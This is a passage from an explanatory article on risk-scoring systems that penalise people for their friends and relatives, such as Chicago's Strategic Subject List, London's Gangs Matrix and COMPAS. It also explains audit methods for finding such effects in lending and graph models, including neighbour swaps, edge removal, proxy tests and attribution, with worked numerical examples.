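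People on the list had more contact with the police and were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Only nine of them were arrested for one, and the standard error is compatible with a ratio anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.7. Chicago police attributed the higher arrest rate to officers searching the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, a model built to find potential victims was used to find suspects. Saunders and colleagues note that this may have helped to catch more people who had shot someone, but warn that it raises questions of privacy and civil rights. Their arrest data cannot show how many of the nine were guilty.

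### Later versions and the end of the list

The developers changed the inputs repeatedly. By the fourth version, 29 per cent of the 400 highest-ranked people were involved in gun violence within 18 months, according to Illinois Institute of Technology figures that Saunders and colleagues cite. That is much better, although the figure includes shootings as well as killings, and offenders as well as victims.

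The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs of the last two versions. The fifth version no longer counted joint arrests, which had been the most direct penalty for associates. It used the person's age at latest arrest, the number of times they had been shot or assaulted, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, the trend in their involvement in crime, and their gang affiliation. The sixth version, launched in January 2019, dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation. The police did not update their training material, which still described an older version that counted joint arrests.

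Other problems remained after the co-arrest links were removed. Everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, about 400,000 people by July 2018, but a gunshot victim who had never been arrested did not. The scores counted arrests that had not led to a conviction. Some people with high scores received a "custom notification", part of a programme meant to connect them with social services, and could then face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The county sheriff, prosecutors and the mayor's office also received the scores. Some officers treated having a score as evidence of gang ties. One district commander thought around 95 per cent of people with a score were gang members, and a district intelligence officer thought all of them were, but about 16 per cent of those with a score under the fifth version were confirmed members.

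The Chicago Office of Inspector General called the scores unreliable, partly because the police had not updated them between August 2016 and January 2019. RAND, the research institute where Saunders and colleagues worked, had evaluated the first version, but the department was already using the fifth by the time RAND published its results. Nobody independently evaluated versions two to five. The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019.

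### A real pattern and a poor list

The idea behind the first version has better support than the list itself. *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence* (Green, Horel and Papachristos, 2017) used Chicago records from 2006 to 2014 to link people whom police had arrested together. The study focused on the largest connected group, 138,163 people, or about 30 per cent of everyone arrested. In its model, each shooting raises the risk for people close to the victim in the network, and this extra risk is highest just after the shooting and then fades.

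The model attributed 63 per cent of the gunshot injuries in this network to contagion. The typical gap between one injury and the injury it was thought to have caused was 83 days. That attribution depends on the model's assumptions about how risk spreads, and it is hard to separate influence from similarity in arrest records, as it is in loan data. For example, two friends may be shot in the same summer because both were drawn into the same dispute.

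For a risk list, prediction matters more than cause. Green and colleagues ranked everyone in the network by predicted risk each day and counted how many of the people shot were in the top 1 per cent. A model using demographics alone placed 4.3 per cent of the victims in that group, the contagion model 5.3 per cent and a combination of the two 6.5 per cent. Adding links to demographics therefore raised the share by about half, but the combined model still missed more than nine victims in ten.

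The daily list, 1 per cent of the network, contains about 1,380 people, and over nine years the combined model caught 728 injuries. Someone on the list therefore had roughly a 1 in 6,200 chance of being shot on a given day, which would be about 6 per cent over a year. That is alarmingly high and a good reason to offer help, but it gives an officer very little reason to treat any particular person as dangerous.

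How the police use the ranking therefore matters as much as its accuracy. Wrongly including someone does little harm if it leads to an offer of counselling or help with moving house, but surveillance would burden many people who would never have been shot, only because someone else was injured. Green and colleagues recommended social services for likely victims and advised against more police surveillance. Green told Communications of the ACM that predicting who would be shot was "much more of a role for public health".

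If a signal fades within months, the list also has to be updated as quickly, but Chicago's scores stayed the same for more than two years. The links between people also depend on whom the police arrest. Two friends who commit the same minor offence are linked in the data if officers arrest them both, but not if they live in a neighbourhood where officers seldom stop anyone. A network built from arrests can therefore show people in heavily policed areas as having more risky associates, even when their friendships and behaviour are the same as those of people elsewhere.

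### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police developed the Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots. According to the *Gangs Matrix Review* by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), it used violence and weapons offences and police intelligence to score people whom the police believed to be in a gang. Associates mattered mainly in the first step, when police decided whether someone belonged to a gang. The person's own record then helped to set a harm band of red, amber or green.

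A person could therefore be on the Matrix with little or no recorded violence. The mayor's first review, in 2018, found that a substantial number of people on it had a harm score of zero. MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022) counted 1,933 people at the end of 2021, about half the 2017 peak. Of these, 65 per cent were in the green band. Removing gang membership from the score would have changed nothing for them, because they were on the database for their membership.

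Most of those listed were young Black men. OnLondon's *Metropolitan Police recommended to 'comprehensively overhaul' its Gangs Matrix database* reported that Black people made up 80 per cent of the Matrix in 2021, and that the 2018 review had found young Black males over-represented even relative to their likelihood of offending or becoming victims. MOPAC later modelled who was listed and found that offending history, including robbery, repeat offending and offending in a group, was the strongest predictor. Ethnicity had a smaller effect that remained after the model allowed for these factors. The analysis relies on offences known to the police, so it cannot show whether officers were equally likely to record young people of different races as offending together.

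In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, concluded that the Metropolitan Police had a valid purpose in keeping its Gangs Matrix database but had broken data protection law in how it used it. *Information Commissioner's investigation into the Metropolitan Police Service's Gangs Matrix* (2018) describes the main failures. The Matrix did not always distinguish victims of crime from offenders, and some boroughs kept informal lists of people who no longer met the criteria. Police could share the data with councils, housing associations and education authorities, and people could be refused services merely for being on the Matrix.

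The first of these failures resembles one in Chicago, where the original list did not distinguish people at risk of violence from people likely to commit it. Data on associates make this mistake easy, because a victim and an offender in the same feud may have the same friends. The label also spread to other public bodies. Amnesty International's *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) found them using "gang association" to assess young people in settings including schools and the immigration service.

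The regulator ordered the police to correct these failures, and the police removed 374 people from the Matrix, according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. The force maintained that the Matrix had "saved lives". In February 2022 the human rights group Liberty brought a legal challenge on behalf of the musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST UK. The police settled that November, days before the hearing. They admitted operating the Matrix unlawfully and agreed to tell people who asked whether they were on it, according to Liberty's *Met to overhaul 'racist' Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022).

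By then the force had removed more than 1,100 people from the Gangs Matrix, nearly two-thirds of the total, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. About the same share had been in the green band a year earlier. In February 2024 the police announced that they would stop using the Matrix. Liberty and the two claimants warned that its replacement would repeat the discrimination (Liberty, *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn*, 2024).

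### Questions about friends and relatives in court

Court and probation staff usually learn about associates by asking. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire by the Canadian psychologists Don Andrews and James Bonta, has 54 items, each worth one point on the risk score. Five items on companions cover whether the person is socially isolated, has some criminal acquaintances or friends, and has few acquaintances or friends outside crime. Another covers whether the person has a criminal relative or spouse.

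Someone with criminal friends, few other friends, and a brother in prison could receive five points from these items. If a court system starts its "moderate" band at 24, those five points would move a person with 20 points from everything else up into that band.

The questionnaire for COMPAS, a commercial tool, has 137 questions. Some ask how many of the defendant's friends have been arrested or belong to a gang, and whether a parent has ever been in jail. The tool's developer has treated the scoring formula as a trade secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much these answers contribute to a particular risk score.

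Answers about friends' arrests also depend on where people live. Suppose two defendants each have ten friends from their own neighbourhood, and the two groups of friends behave the same way, but the police have arrested 5 per cent of people in one neighbourhood and 15 per cent in the other. If the arrests are independent, the first defendant has a 40 per cent chance of having at least one friend with an arrest record, and the second has an 80 per cent chance.

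Having criminal companions predicts reoffending to some extent. In a 1996 review of 131 studies, the psychologists Paul Gendreau, Tracy Little and Claire Goggin found an average correlation of about 0.18 between the two. In a group where half the defendants have criminal companions and half of all defendants reoffend, this correlation would mean that 59 per cent of those with criminal companions reoffend, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

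This correlation does not show how much the questions add once a court knows the defendant's age and record. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with simpler predictions for about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, and a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions about 67 per cent. The comparison gives a court no reason to think it needs the questions about companions, though it does not test them separately and they may count for little in the score.

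The leading American case on these scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge referred to the score before sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

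Loomis argued that the secret formula kept him from checking whether the score was accurate, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It allowed judges to consider the score alongside other evidence, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a written warning to judges that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups of offenders, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority defendants.

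The ruling limits how much the points added for a defendant's associates can affect a sentence, but it does not restrict the questions used to assign those points. Loomis did not challenge the questions about friends and relatives, and in 2017 the United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A Wisconsin defendant could still receive a higher score because of a friend's arrests and have no way to find out how many points those arrests added.

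## Tests that show whether a model relies on associates

The simplest way to learn how much a friend's arrest added to a defendant's score is to run the formula twice, with the arrest and without it. An auditor who can run a lender's model can test the effect of friends' repayment records the same way, even if nobody knows what the model learned in training. The result depends on how the auditor changes the data, so it helps to follow one example through several tests.

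Two hundred applicants, in two groups of 100, all have the same payment record, worth +1. Each has three friends, and the score is 0.4 times the applicant's own record plus 0.2 times each friend's, using the weights from the credit model described earlier. In the first group, every friend has a record of 0.2, so every applicant scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. In the second group, every friend has a record of −0.4, so every applicant scores 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.16. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.3 or more, so it approves the whole first group and refuses the whole second group, although the model has no data on group membership. Without the friends' data, all 200 applicants would have the same score.

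### Swapping the friends

In a neighbour-swap test, the auditor keeps a person's own data fixed, replaces the data of their associates and records how the score changes. The steps are:

1. Score the applicant as usual.
2. Pick a donor, another person whose friends will stand in for the applicant's.
3. Give the applicant the donor's friends, keeping the number of friends the same.
4. Score the applicant again, and note the change in score and whether the decision flips.
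5. Repeat with many donors and average the results.

The survey *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022) describes two similar measures for tests that change people's protected characteristics: the share of people whose predicted label changes, and the average difference between the two predictions.

If a member of the second group receives friends from the first, the score rises from 0.16 to 0.52 and the lender approves the loan. Nothing else about the applicant has changed, so the friends' data decided the outcome. The result does not show whether those data predict repayment accurately or whether using them is illegal.

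The size of the effect depends on the choice of donor:

| Friends swapped in | Decisions that flip, first group | Decisions that flip, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Those of someone in the first group | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Those of a random person from either group | about 50 | about 50 |
| Three friends with the average record of all friends (−0.1) | 0 | 100 |
| Those of someone in the same postcode, if the groups live apart | 0 | 0 |

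Auditors need to measure both how much the score changes and whether the lender's decision changes. A second-group applicant whose own record is −1 scores −0.64 before the swap and −0.28 after it. The gain is the same 0.36, but the lender refuses the loan either way.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a test that replaces a candidate's protected characteristics and listed proxies with those of an advantaged group, then scores the candidate again. This takes two runs of the model per decision. On census data that stood in for job applications, the size of the score change identified flipped decisions, where the score crossed the cutoff, with an AUC of 0.963 (0.5 is chance). The share of a score that came from protected inputs did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.265. A reviewer who checked the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest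 score changes would have found 55 per cent of the candidates harmed by those inputs.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look that the test finds discrimination, because Barach counted a decision as biased if it flipped when the method scored it again. The same procedure therefore produced both the prediction and the answer it was checked against, and an auditor can see the flips after the second run. The experiment does show that reviewers with little time should look at score changes before shares of the score.

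A neighbour swap also misses any route that the auditor forgets to change. If the lender stores a group-average variable, such as the default rate of an applicant's college, swapping the applicant's friends does not change it. Nor does the swap change a friends' average that the lender calculated last month and stored for the model to use. Barach reports a similar limit, that the test misses proxies nobody has listed.

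### People who could not exist

Swapping associates at random can give a 19-year-old student three retired friends in another country. If the training data contain nobody like that, the model's score for the student is an extrapolation and may be a poor guide to how it scores real applicants.

Tests that change a person's protected characteristics have the same problem. Wang and colleagues point out that changing someone's race without changing related facts such as income or postal code can produce an unrealistic person. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022) also object, in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, that earlier methods changed only an applicant's own race, although a bank's decision could also depend on the race of the applicant's close contacts.

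GEAR, a method by Ma and colleagues, is the published method most similar to the neighbour-swap test. It first narrows the network to each person's most influential neighbours. A second model then learns how other facts and links vary with the protected characteristic, and generates versions of each person in which either the person's own characteristic or the neighbours' is different. GEAR uses these versions to train a fairer model, but an auditor could use them to test an existing one. The results would depend on assumptions about what race causes, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the true causes are often unknown.

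The neighbour swap in the example changes friends' repayment records, not their race. The lender's model has no input for race, so relabelling only the friends' race would leave all 200 scores unchanged, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that friends have no effect.

*Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) considers even GEAR's generated people unrealistic and describes another method, CAF, that searches for suitable comparisons among people already in the data. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual* (2023), which introduced CAF, objects that there are no real cases to check generated people against.

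An auditor can apply the same idea to friends by choosing donors who resemble the applicant in age, income and postcode. This makes the swapped applicants more plausible, but the test can then miss a model's reliance on friends. In the last row of the table, every available donor has the same sort of friends as the applicant, so the swap changes nothing and a lender that refuses a whole group passes the test. Reporting results for both random and matched donors would expose this problem, because a large effect with random donors that disappears with matched donors shows that the groups barely overlap.

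### Taking the friends away

The auditor can instead remove associates' data, and there are two ways to do that without retraining. One is to delete the links and let the model recalculate its weights, as it would for an applicant with fewer friends. The other is to keep the weights and silence what comes through the links. In the example, the applicant's own record has a weight of 2/(2 + n), where n is the number of friends, so the two versions give a member of the second group different scores:

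| Friends removed | Weights recalculated | Weights kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Two | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The number of friends an auditor must remove before the applicant's loan is approved depends on whether the weights are recalculated. It is one with recalculated weights and two with the original weights.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, studied this choice in graph neural networks and proved that the two versions agree if a model adds up neighbours' contributions with fixed weights. In their experiments, the versions agreed to within 0.00001 for all nine sets of such models. They can disagree when a neighbour's weight depends on how many other neighbours there are, as it does in two common designs.

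They then used each version to rank links by importance, and tested each ranking under both versions. In nine of the 11 comparisons they could report for those two designs, each ranking did better under the version used to build it. Their data were molecules, online discussions and artificial networks, so the size of the effect in lending is unknown, but the problem comes from the arithmetic of the models and would apply to any network. They do not call either version correct, and recommend that researchers state which one they used.

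Keeping the weights also requires the tester to choose a value to replace a friend's data. In the example, 0 represents an average record. If the input were a count of missed payments, replacing a friend's data with 0 would give that friend a perfect record.

### Retraining without the friends

Training a new model without associates' data tests whether lenders need the data, while removing the data without retraining tests whether the present model uses it. The answers can differ. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues proved in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (2023) that a graph model may keep using links unrelated to the outcome, even with unlimited training data. If a retrained model is as accurate as the old one, the lender has little reason to keep the links. In Qian and colleagues' German credit results, for example, links added almost no accuracy and widened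 the gap between men and women fivefold.

Retraining can also hide a penalty by moving it to another input. Suppose the city has two postcodes, and 80 of the 100 people in each group live in the postcode where their group is the majority. The lender deletes the friends' data, and the new model instead uses the average record of past borrowers in the applicant's postcode. If those borrowers resemble the applicants' friends, the averages are 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 in one postcode and −0.28 in the other. If the new model gives this input the 0.6 weight that friends had, residents of the first postcode score 0.45 and residents of the second score 0.23.

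The retrained model still refuses most of the second group (80 people) and now also refuses 20 people in the first, whose friends have good records. It contains no data about friends, so it passes any test that changes that data. An auditor who had only removed the friends' data without retraining would have predicted that all 200 people would get loans. Together, the two results show that the old model relied on friends and that the postcode can largely replace them.

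A retrained model also differs from the old one by chance, because training usually starts from random values. The auditor should train both models several times and compare the averages.

### The two-part proxy test

The tests described so far look for any effect of associates, whether or not it is related to group membership. A proxy test looks for inputs or calculations that reveal a protected characteristic. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) counts something as a proxy only if it is associated with the characteristic and influences the decision.

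For a component X of the model and a protected characteristic Z, they measure association as

association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty left in X once Z is known, H(Z|X) is the reverse, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the chance that a decision changes when one person's value for the component is replaced with that of another person picked at random.

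In the example, the friends' average takes one value in the first group and another in the second, so its association with the group is 1. Half of all random replacements for the average come from the other group and flip the decision, so the average has an influence of 0.5. This is the same calculation as a neighbour swap with random donors. The applicants' own records are all +1, so their association and influence are both 0.

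The association measure depends on how well the proxy and the group predict each other, so it can make a strong proxy look weak. Suppose every applicant's friends had a slightly different average, higher for everyone in the first group than for anyone in the second. The average would still identify each person's group, but knowing the group would no longer be enough to work out the average, and the association would fall to 0.13. A later step in the model, which checks whether the average is high enough for approval, would still have an association of 1 with the group. Datta and colleagues therefore examine every calculation inside the model as well as its inputs.

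Examining a model's internal calculations also reveals discrimination that has been deliberately hidden. For example, a bank could use postcodes to favour white applicants and hide this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Approval rates by race would then look equal, so comparing outcomes would not reveal the discrimination, but a calculation inside the model would still predict race and decide who gets an offer.

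Datta and colleagues tried the test on a model that predicted high income from census data, with gender deleted. The model checked relationship status first, whose values include "husband" and "wife", and the test found that it was both strongly associated with gender and influential in the model's predictions. A positive result is a reason to look closer, not a finding of discrimination. For instance, the test flagged joblessness in a credit model, but Datta and colleagues suggest that a lender could justify using it, and they leave that judgement to people.

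The test can miss penalties for associates that do not follow group lines. If the lender refuses everyone with a defaulting sibling, and this affects equal numbers from both races, the sibling's default influences the decision but has an association of 0 with race. The model would pass the test even though Nora would lose her loan. A neighbour swap would detect the penalty.

### Signals spread over many inputs

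Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss many weak proxies that matter only together. Suppose the lender deletes friends' records but keeps 25 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as which shops they use. For each fact, the answer is yes for 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. The squared correlation between one fact and the group is 0.04, but weak signals add up, as friends' addresses did in the earlier example. If the facts are otherwise unrelated, the squared correlation between the number of yes answers and the group is 0.51. A lender that approved people with at least 13 yes answers would approve about 85 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second.

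*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) presents a test for models that add up weighted inputs, like the one in the example. The test searches for any combination of those weighted inputs, at full or reduced strength, that acts as a proxy. It measures a combination's association as its squared correlation with the protected characteristic, and its influence as its variance divided by the variance of the whole score. The friends' part of the example score has the maximum association of 1, and its influence is also 1 because it accounts for all the variation in scores.

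One model tested with the search predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities. None of its 90 inputs measured race directly, but a combination of 58 of them had an association of 0.85 with a community's racial make-up, compared with 0.73 for the strongest single input. Deleting that input would have achieved little, because the others could form nearly as strong a proxy.

Tests that check one input at a time have trouble even with a strong proxy if it is confined to a few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, created artificial inputs with a known link to a group that made up 20 per cent of the population. In one, the link was spread smoothly over the whole range of values. In another, it was confined to a narrow pocket of values where nearly everybody belonged to the group. A value that appeared for only 1 per cent of people formed the third. At the strongest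 setting, the usual measures gave these results:

| Measure | Smooth link | Narrow pocket | Rare value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (0 = none) | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| AUC (0.5 = guessing) | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Highest share of the group in any range of values | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The last row is Sharma's own test. It flags an input if the group's share reaches a threshold in some range of the input's values. For a group that makes up 20 per cent of people, an illustrative threshold of 83 per cent means the odds of belonging to the group are 19 times higher inside the range than overall. The test also had limits. At a moderate setting, the average result for the three inputs was between 0.74 and 0.81, so all of them would typically have passed.

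This approach suits an input such as "has a friend in default", which may be rare but revealing. All 25 shopping facts would pass, because none raises the odds of membership by more than half. Sharma, who works for the online lender Upstart, limits the claim to single inputs. In one of the experiments, two inputs passed the test separately but revealed the group when combined.

An auditor can adapt a method from Aliverti, Lum and colleagues (2018), *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling*, which adjusts all the inputs at once so that none correlates with the protected characteristic, then trains a model on the result. If the gap between groups disappears, the old model's gap came from information about the group, however many inputs carried it. The adjustment is guaranteed to remove the group's influence only for models that add up weighted inputs.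 Suppose everyone in one group has friends with a record of 0, while in the other group, half have friends with a record of +1 and half have friends with a record of −1. Both groups average 0, so there is no correlation to remove, but a model that responds to extreme records can still distinguish them.

### Blaming particular links

Attribution methods divide a single prediction among the links and facts that produced it. *GNNExplainer* (2019), an early method for graph neural networks, needs no retraining. It learns a weight for each link and keeps the weight high only for links needed to preserve the prediction. Integrated Gradients, a more general method, gradually turns the links from off to on and adds up each link's effect along the way, and these effects sum to the total change in the score.

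An applicant in the second group has a score of 0.16, which is the sum of 0.40 from the applicant's own record and −0.08 from each of three friends. Of all these tests, this breakdown gives an individual the clearest account of a penalty for associates, because it shows which friends lowered the score. The breakdown is also exact as long as the auditor keeps the weights fixed, because the score is a simple sum.

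With recalculated weights, the starting point is 1.00, the score of someone with no friends in the data, and each friend of a second-group applicant lowers the score by 0.28 points. In the first group, each friend adds 0.04 with fixed weights but subtracts 0.16 with recalculated weights. The sign changes because a friend with a record of 0.2 is better than an average friend but worse than no friend, since the applicant's own record is +1. The same applicant could therefore be told that their friends raised their score or lowered it, depending on which weights are used.

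For real graph models, attributions can also be wrong. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attribution methods by removing links in the order each method ranked them and checking whether the model's output fell faster than when links were removed at random. A score of 0.5 means no better than random. For predictions about individual items in a network, Integrated Gradients scored 0.87 and GNNExplainer 0.54. GraphMask, another method that learns which links to keep, scored 0.43, but the test counts ties as failures, so a score below 0.5 need not mean that a ranking is worse than chance. GNNExplainer may also have scored lower because its usual version silences links, while the test deletes them. None of the networks in the benchmark contained loans.

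The choice of method therefore matters a good deal to a borrower who receives such an explanation. Several of the researchers work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the team's software can turn attributions into sentences. Their example for a refused loan includes "The model also considered connections to 3 accounts with prior defaults." The researchers did not test the quality of these sentences.

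Some graph models produce an explanation along with each prediction. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) showed that such models can predict as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they decide. An attacker, such as a dishonest developer, can plant these explanations to hide the use of a protected characteristic, and they can also arise by accident. Most existing measures of whether an explanation is faithful missed some of them, but a new measure introduced in the paper detected them reliably. An earlier paper, *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025), found that an explanation can look faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

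Methods that only delete links also miss penalties for having too few of them. *ATEX-CF* (2026) gives a loan example in which removing links only hurts the applicant, and argues that adding links can reveal a model that relies too heavily on particular people. In the two-group example, a member of the second group who gains a fourth friend with a record of +1 rises from 0.16 to exactly 0.30 and gets the loan, an effect that deleting links would not reveal.

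### What each test needs

| Test | Access to the model | Group membership of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour swap | Run it on altered friends' data | Only to compare groups |
| Removal without retraining | Run it on altered links, or change its internal steps to keep the weights | Only to compare groups |
| Removal with retraining | Training data, past outcomes and training method | Only to compare groups |
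| Two-part proxy test | The model's code | Required |
| Integrated Gradients | Internal calculations | Not needed |

If the lender's system looks up an applicant's friends itself, an auditor running a neighbour swap needs to be able to change the network of friends that the model uses, not just submit applications. Datta and colleagues tested simpler models, mainly decision trees, and expected that deep learning would need new techniques, so their test does not transfer directly to a large graph neural network. The test also assumes that the lender cooperates, because a developer can hide a proxy by rewriting the model so that the proxy never appears as a separate step.

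Data on group membership is often missing as well. Sharma notes that lenders usually estimate race from surnames and addresses, which pulls every group share towards the overall average. A true proxy can then fall below the threshold unless the auditor lowers the threshold.

An outsider who has a model's scores and inputs can build an imitation of the model and test the imitation. Yeom and colleagues did this for Chicago's Strategic Subject List, using the city's published scores for 290,085 people. They found only weak proxies for race, and the strongest ones depended largely on gang membership. Their imitation accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the scores, so they could have missed something in the other 20 per cent. The eight inputs appear to be those of the list's fifth version, which no longer counted joint arrests, so the result does not rule out a problem in the earlier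 versions that did.

An outsider can show from scores alone that people are treated differently, but can rarely show why. Someone who obtained the 200 scores in the example and the applicants' payment records would find that people with equal records got unequal scores, so something else must affect the scores. But the friends' average and the group always vary together in these data, as does the postcode if the groups live apart, so no statistical method can determine which one the model uses. The outsider would need to find people who break the pattern, such as members of the second group whose friends have good records.

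The outsider can also wait for a friend's record to change. If one friend of a second-group applicant clears a debt and that friend's record rises from −0.4 to 0.6, the applicant's score rises by 0.2 to 0.36, although nothing in the applicant's own file has changed. The score could also rise because the lender updated its model that month or because the whole neighbourhood became better off, so the outsider should compare the applicant with similar people whose friends' records stayed the same. This requires repeated scores for many people, and their friends' permission to look at the friends' records too.

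## Audits that compare outcomes between groups

People outside a lender can rarely run its model. At best, they have a list of applicants and the terms the lender offered each of them. An outcome audit uses such a list to check whether one group does worse than another, whatever the cause. These audits rely mainly on two statistics. The definitions here come from Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), one of the civil rights law firm's four reports on the online lender Upstart.

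The adverse impact ratio applies to yes-or-no decisions:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of the comparison group

If a lender approves 45 per cent of Black applicants and 60 per cent of white ones, the ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The standardised mean difference applies to amounts such as interest rates:

standardised mean difference = (average of the protected group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation across all applicants

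If Black borrowers pay 21 per cent on average and white borrowers 19 per cent, and rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference is 2/8 = 0.25 standard deviations.

American employment regulators have long used 0.80 as a rough warning line for the ratio. Relman Colfax set a stricter line of 0.90 for loan approvals, and 0.30 for the standardised difference in interest rates. It reasoned that a lender can change an automated model and measure the effect much more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring process. The firm also required that the gap be unlikely to have arisen by chance. If a lender approves 18 of 40 Black applicants and 24 of 40 white ones, the ratio is 0.75, but the gap does not meet that condition. With the same approval rates and 100 applicants in each group, it just does.

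The ratio of two groups' approval rates can be close to 1 even when their refusal rates are very different. If a lender approves 95 per cent of one group and 99 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.96, but the lender refuses the first group five times as often. A lender's ceiling on predicted rates can also determine whether a gap appears in approvals or in prices. A bank that refuses anyone above a low ceiling will show the gap in approvals, while a bank with a high ceiling will approve most of the same people and show the gap in prices.

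Relman Colfax compared the groups without first adjusting for credit history. Adjusting for a lender's criteria assumes that they are the best available, which is what the audit is supposed to check. In the last section's example of 200 applicants, the lender approved all of one group and none of the other, a ratio of 0, because of their friends' records. An auditor who adjusted for friends' records would have attributed the whole gap to those records and dismissed it.

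### Race from a surname and an address

Outside mortgage lending, American lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, so auditors estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts from the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and updates it using the applicant's address. Suppose half the people with the surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The odds that the applicant is Black rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent.

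Relman Colfax then counted each person toward each group in proportion to these probabilities, so someone with a 50 per cent chance of being Black and a 50 per cent chance of being white counted as half a member of each group. The firm did not test for gaps affecting Native American or multiracial applicants because the method is too unreliable for them.

Errors in estimating applicants' race can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 45 per cent of Black applicants and 60 per cent of white ones, wherever they live. Half of all applicants come from an area that is 80 per cent Black and 20 per cent white, and half from an area with the reverse proportions. Surnames give no further information about race. The lender approves 48 per cent of applicants from the first area and 57 per cent from the second. Weighting each applicant by the racial proportions of their area gives estimated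 approval rates of 49.8 per cent for Black applicants and 55.2 per cent for white ones. The true ratio between the rates is 0.75, but the estimated ratio is 0.902, just above a threshold of 0.90.

Some auditors assign a person to a group only if the probability is at least 80 per cent and drop everybody else, which can exaggerate a gap. For example, suppose three areas of equal size are 90, 50 and 10 per cent Black, and a lender approves 45, 55 and 65 per cent of their residents, with no difference by race within an area. The true ratio of the Black approval rate to the rate for everyone else is 0.82, and proportional weighting gives exactly that. The 80 per cent rule drops the mixed area and gives 45/65, or 0.69.

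Proportional weighting works only when the lender treats neighbours alike. If a score uses friends' records, Black and white neighbours whose friends are mostly of their own race can get different scores, and the estimate will then understate the gap between the two groups.

### Measuring groups through friendships

*Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (Liu and Usunier, 2023) proposes a measure that needs no estimate of race. It assumes that, because of homophily, a large difference in outcomes between distant parts of a social network probably reflects a difference between groups such as races, religions or classes.

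The method first works out from the pattern of links how similar each pair of people is. It then replaces each person's outcome with an average over the whole population, in which similar people count for more. Finally it measures how unequal these averages are. In one version,

inequality = variance of the averages / (2 × overall mean²)

This measure equals the ordinary inequality between groups if members of a group are fully similar to one another and not at all similar to outsiders. For the 200 applicants, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the averages are then 1 and 0, and the measure is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If only 80 per cent of the weight in each person's average comes from their own group, the averages become 0.8 and 0.2 and the measure drops to 0.18, although the lender's decisions have not changed.

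Liu and Usunier's measure gets worse when bad outcomes cluster in one part of the network, so it could detect a penalty for associates that doesn't follow racial lines, such as a lender refusing a whole circle of friends after one of them goes bankrupt. Individual fairness measures instead check that similar people are treated alike, so they can improve as a model spreads one person's bad record to friends.

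It would also react if the members of that circle were all poor payers, because people choose friends by many traits that the law does not protect. Liu and Usunier work out limits on the effect of such traits and discuss cases where the assumption fails. In their experiments on classification, recommendation and the spread of information, the method reduced inequality between protected groups without using group labels. To apply it, however, a lender would need a map of its applicants' social ties, which is the data critics least want lenders to have.

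### Why deleting inputs does not settle the matter

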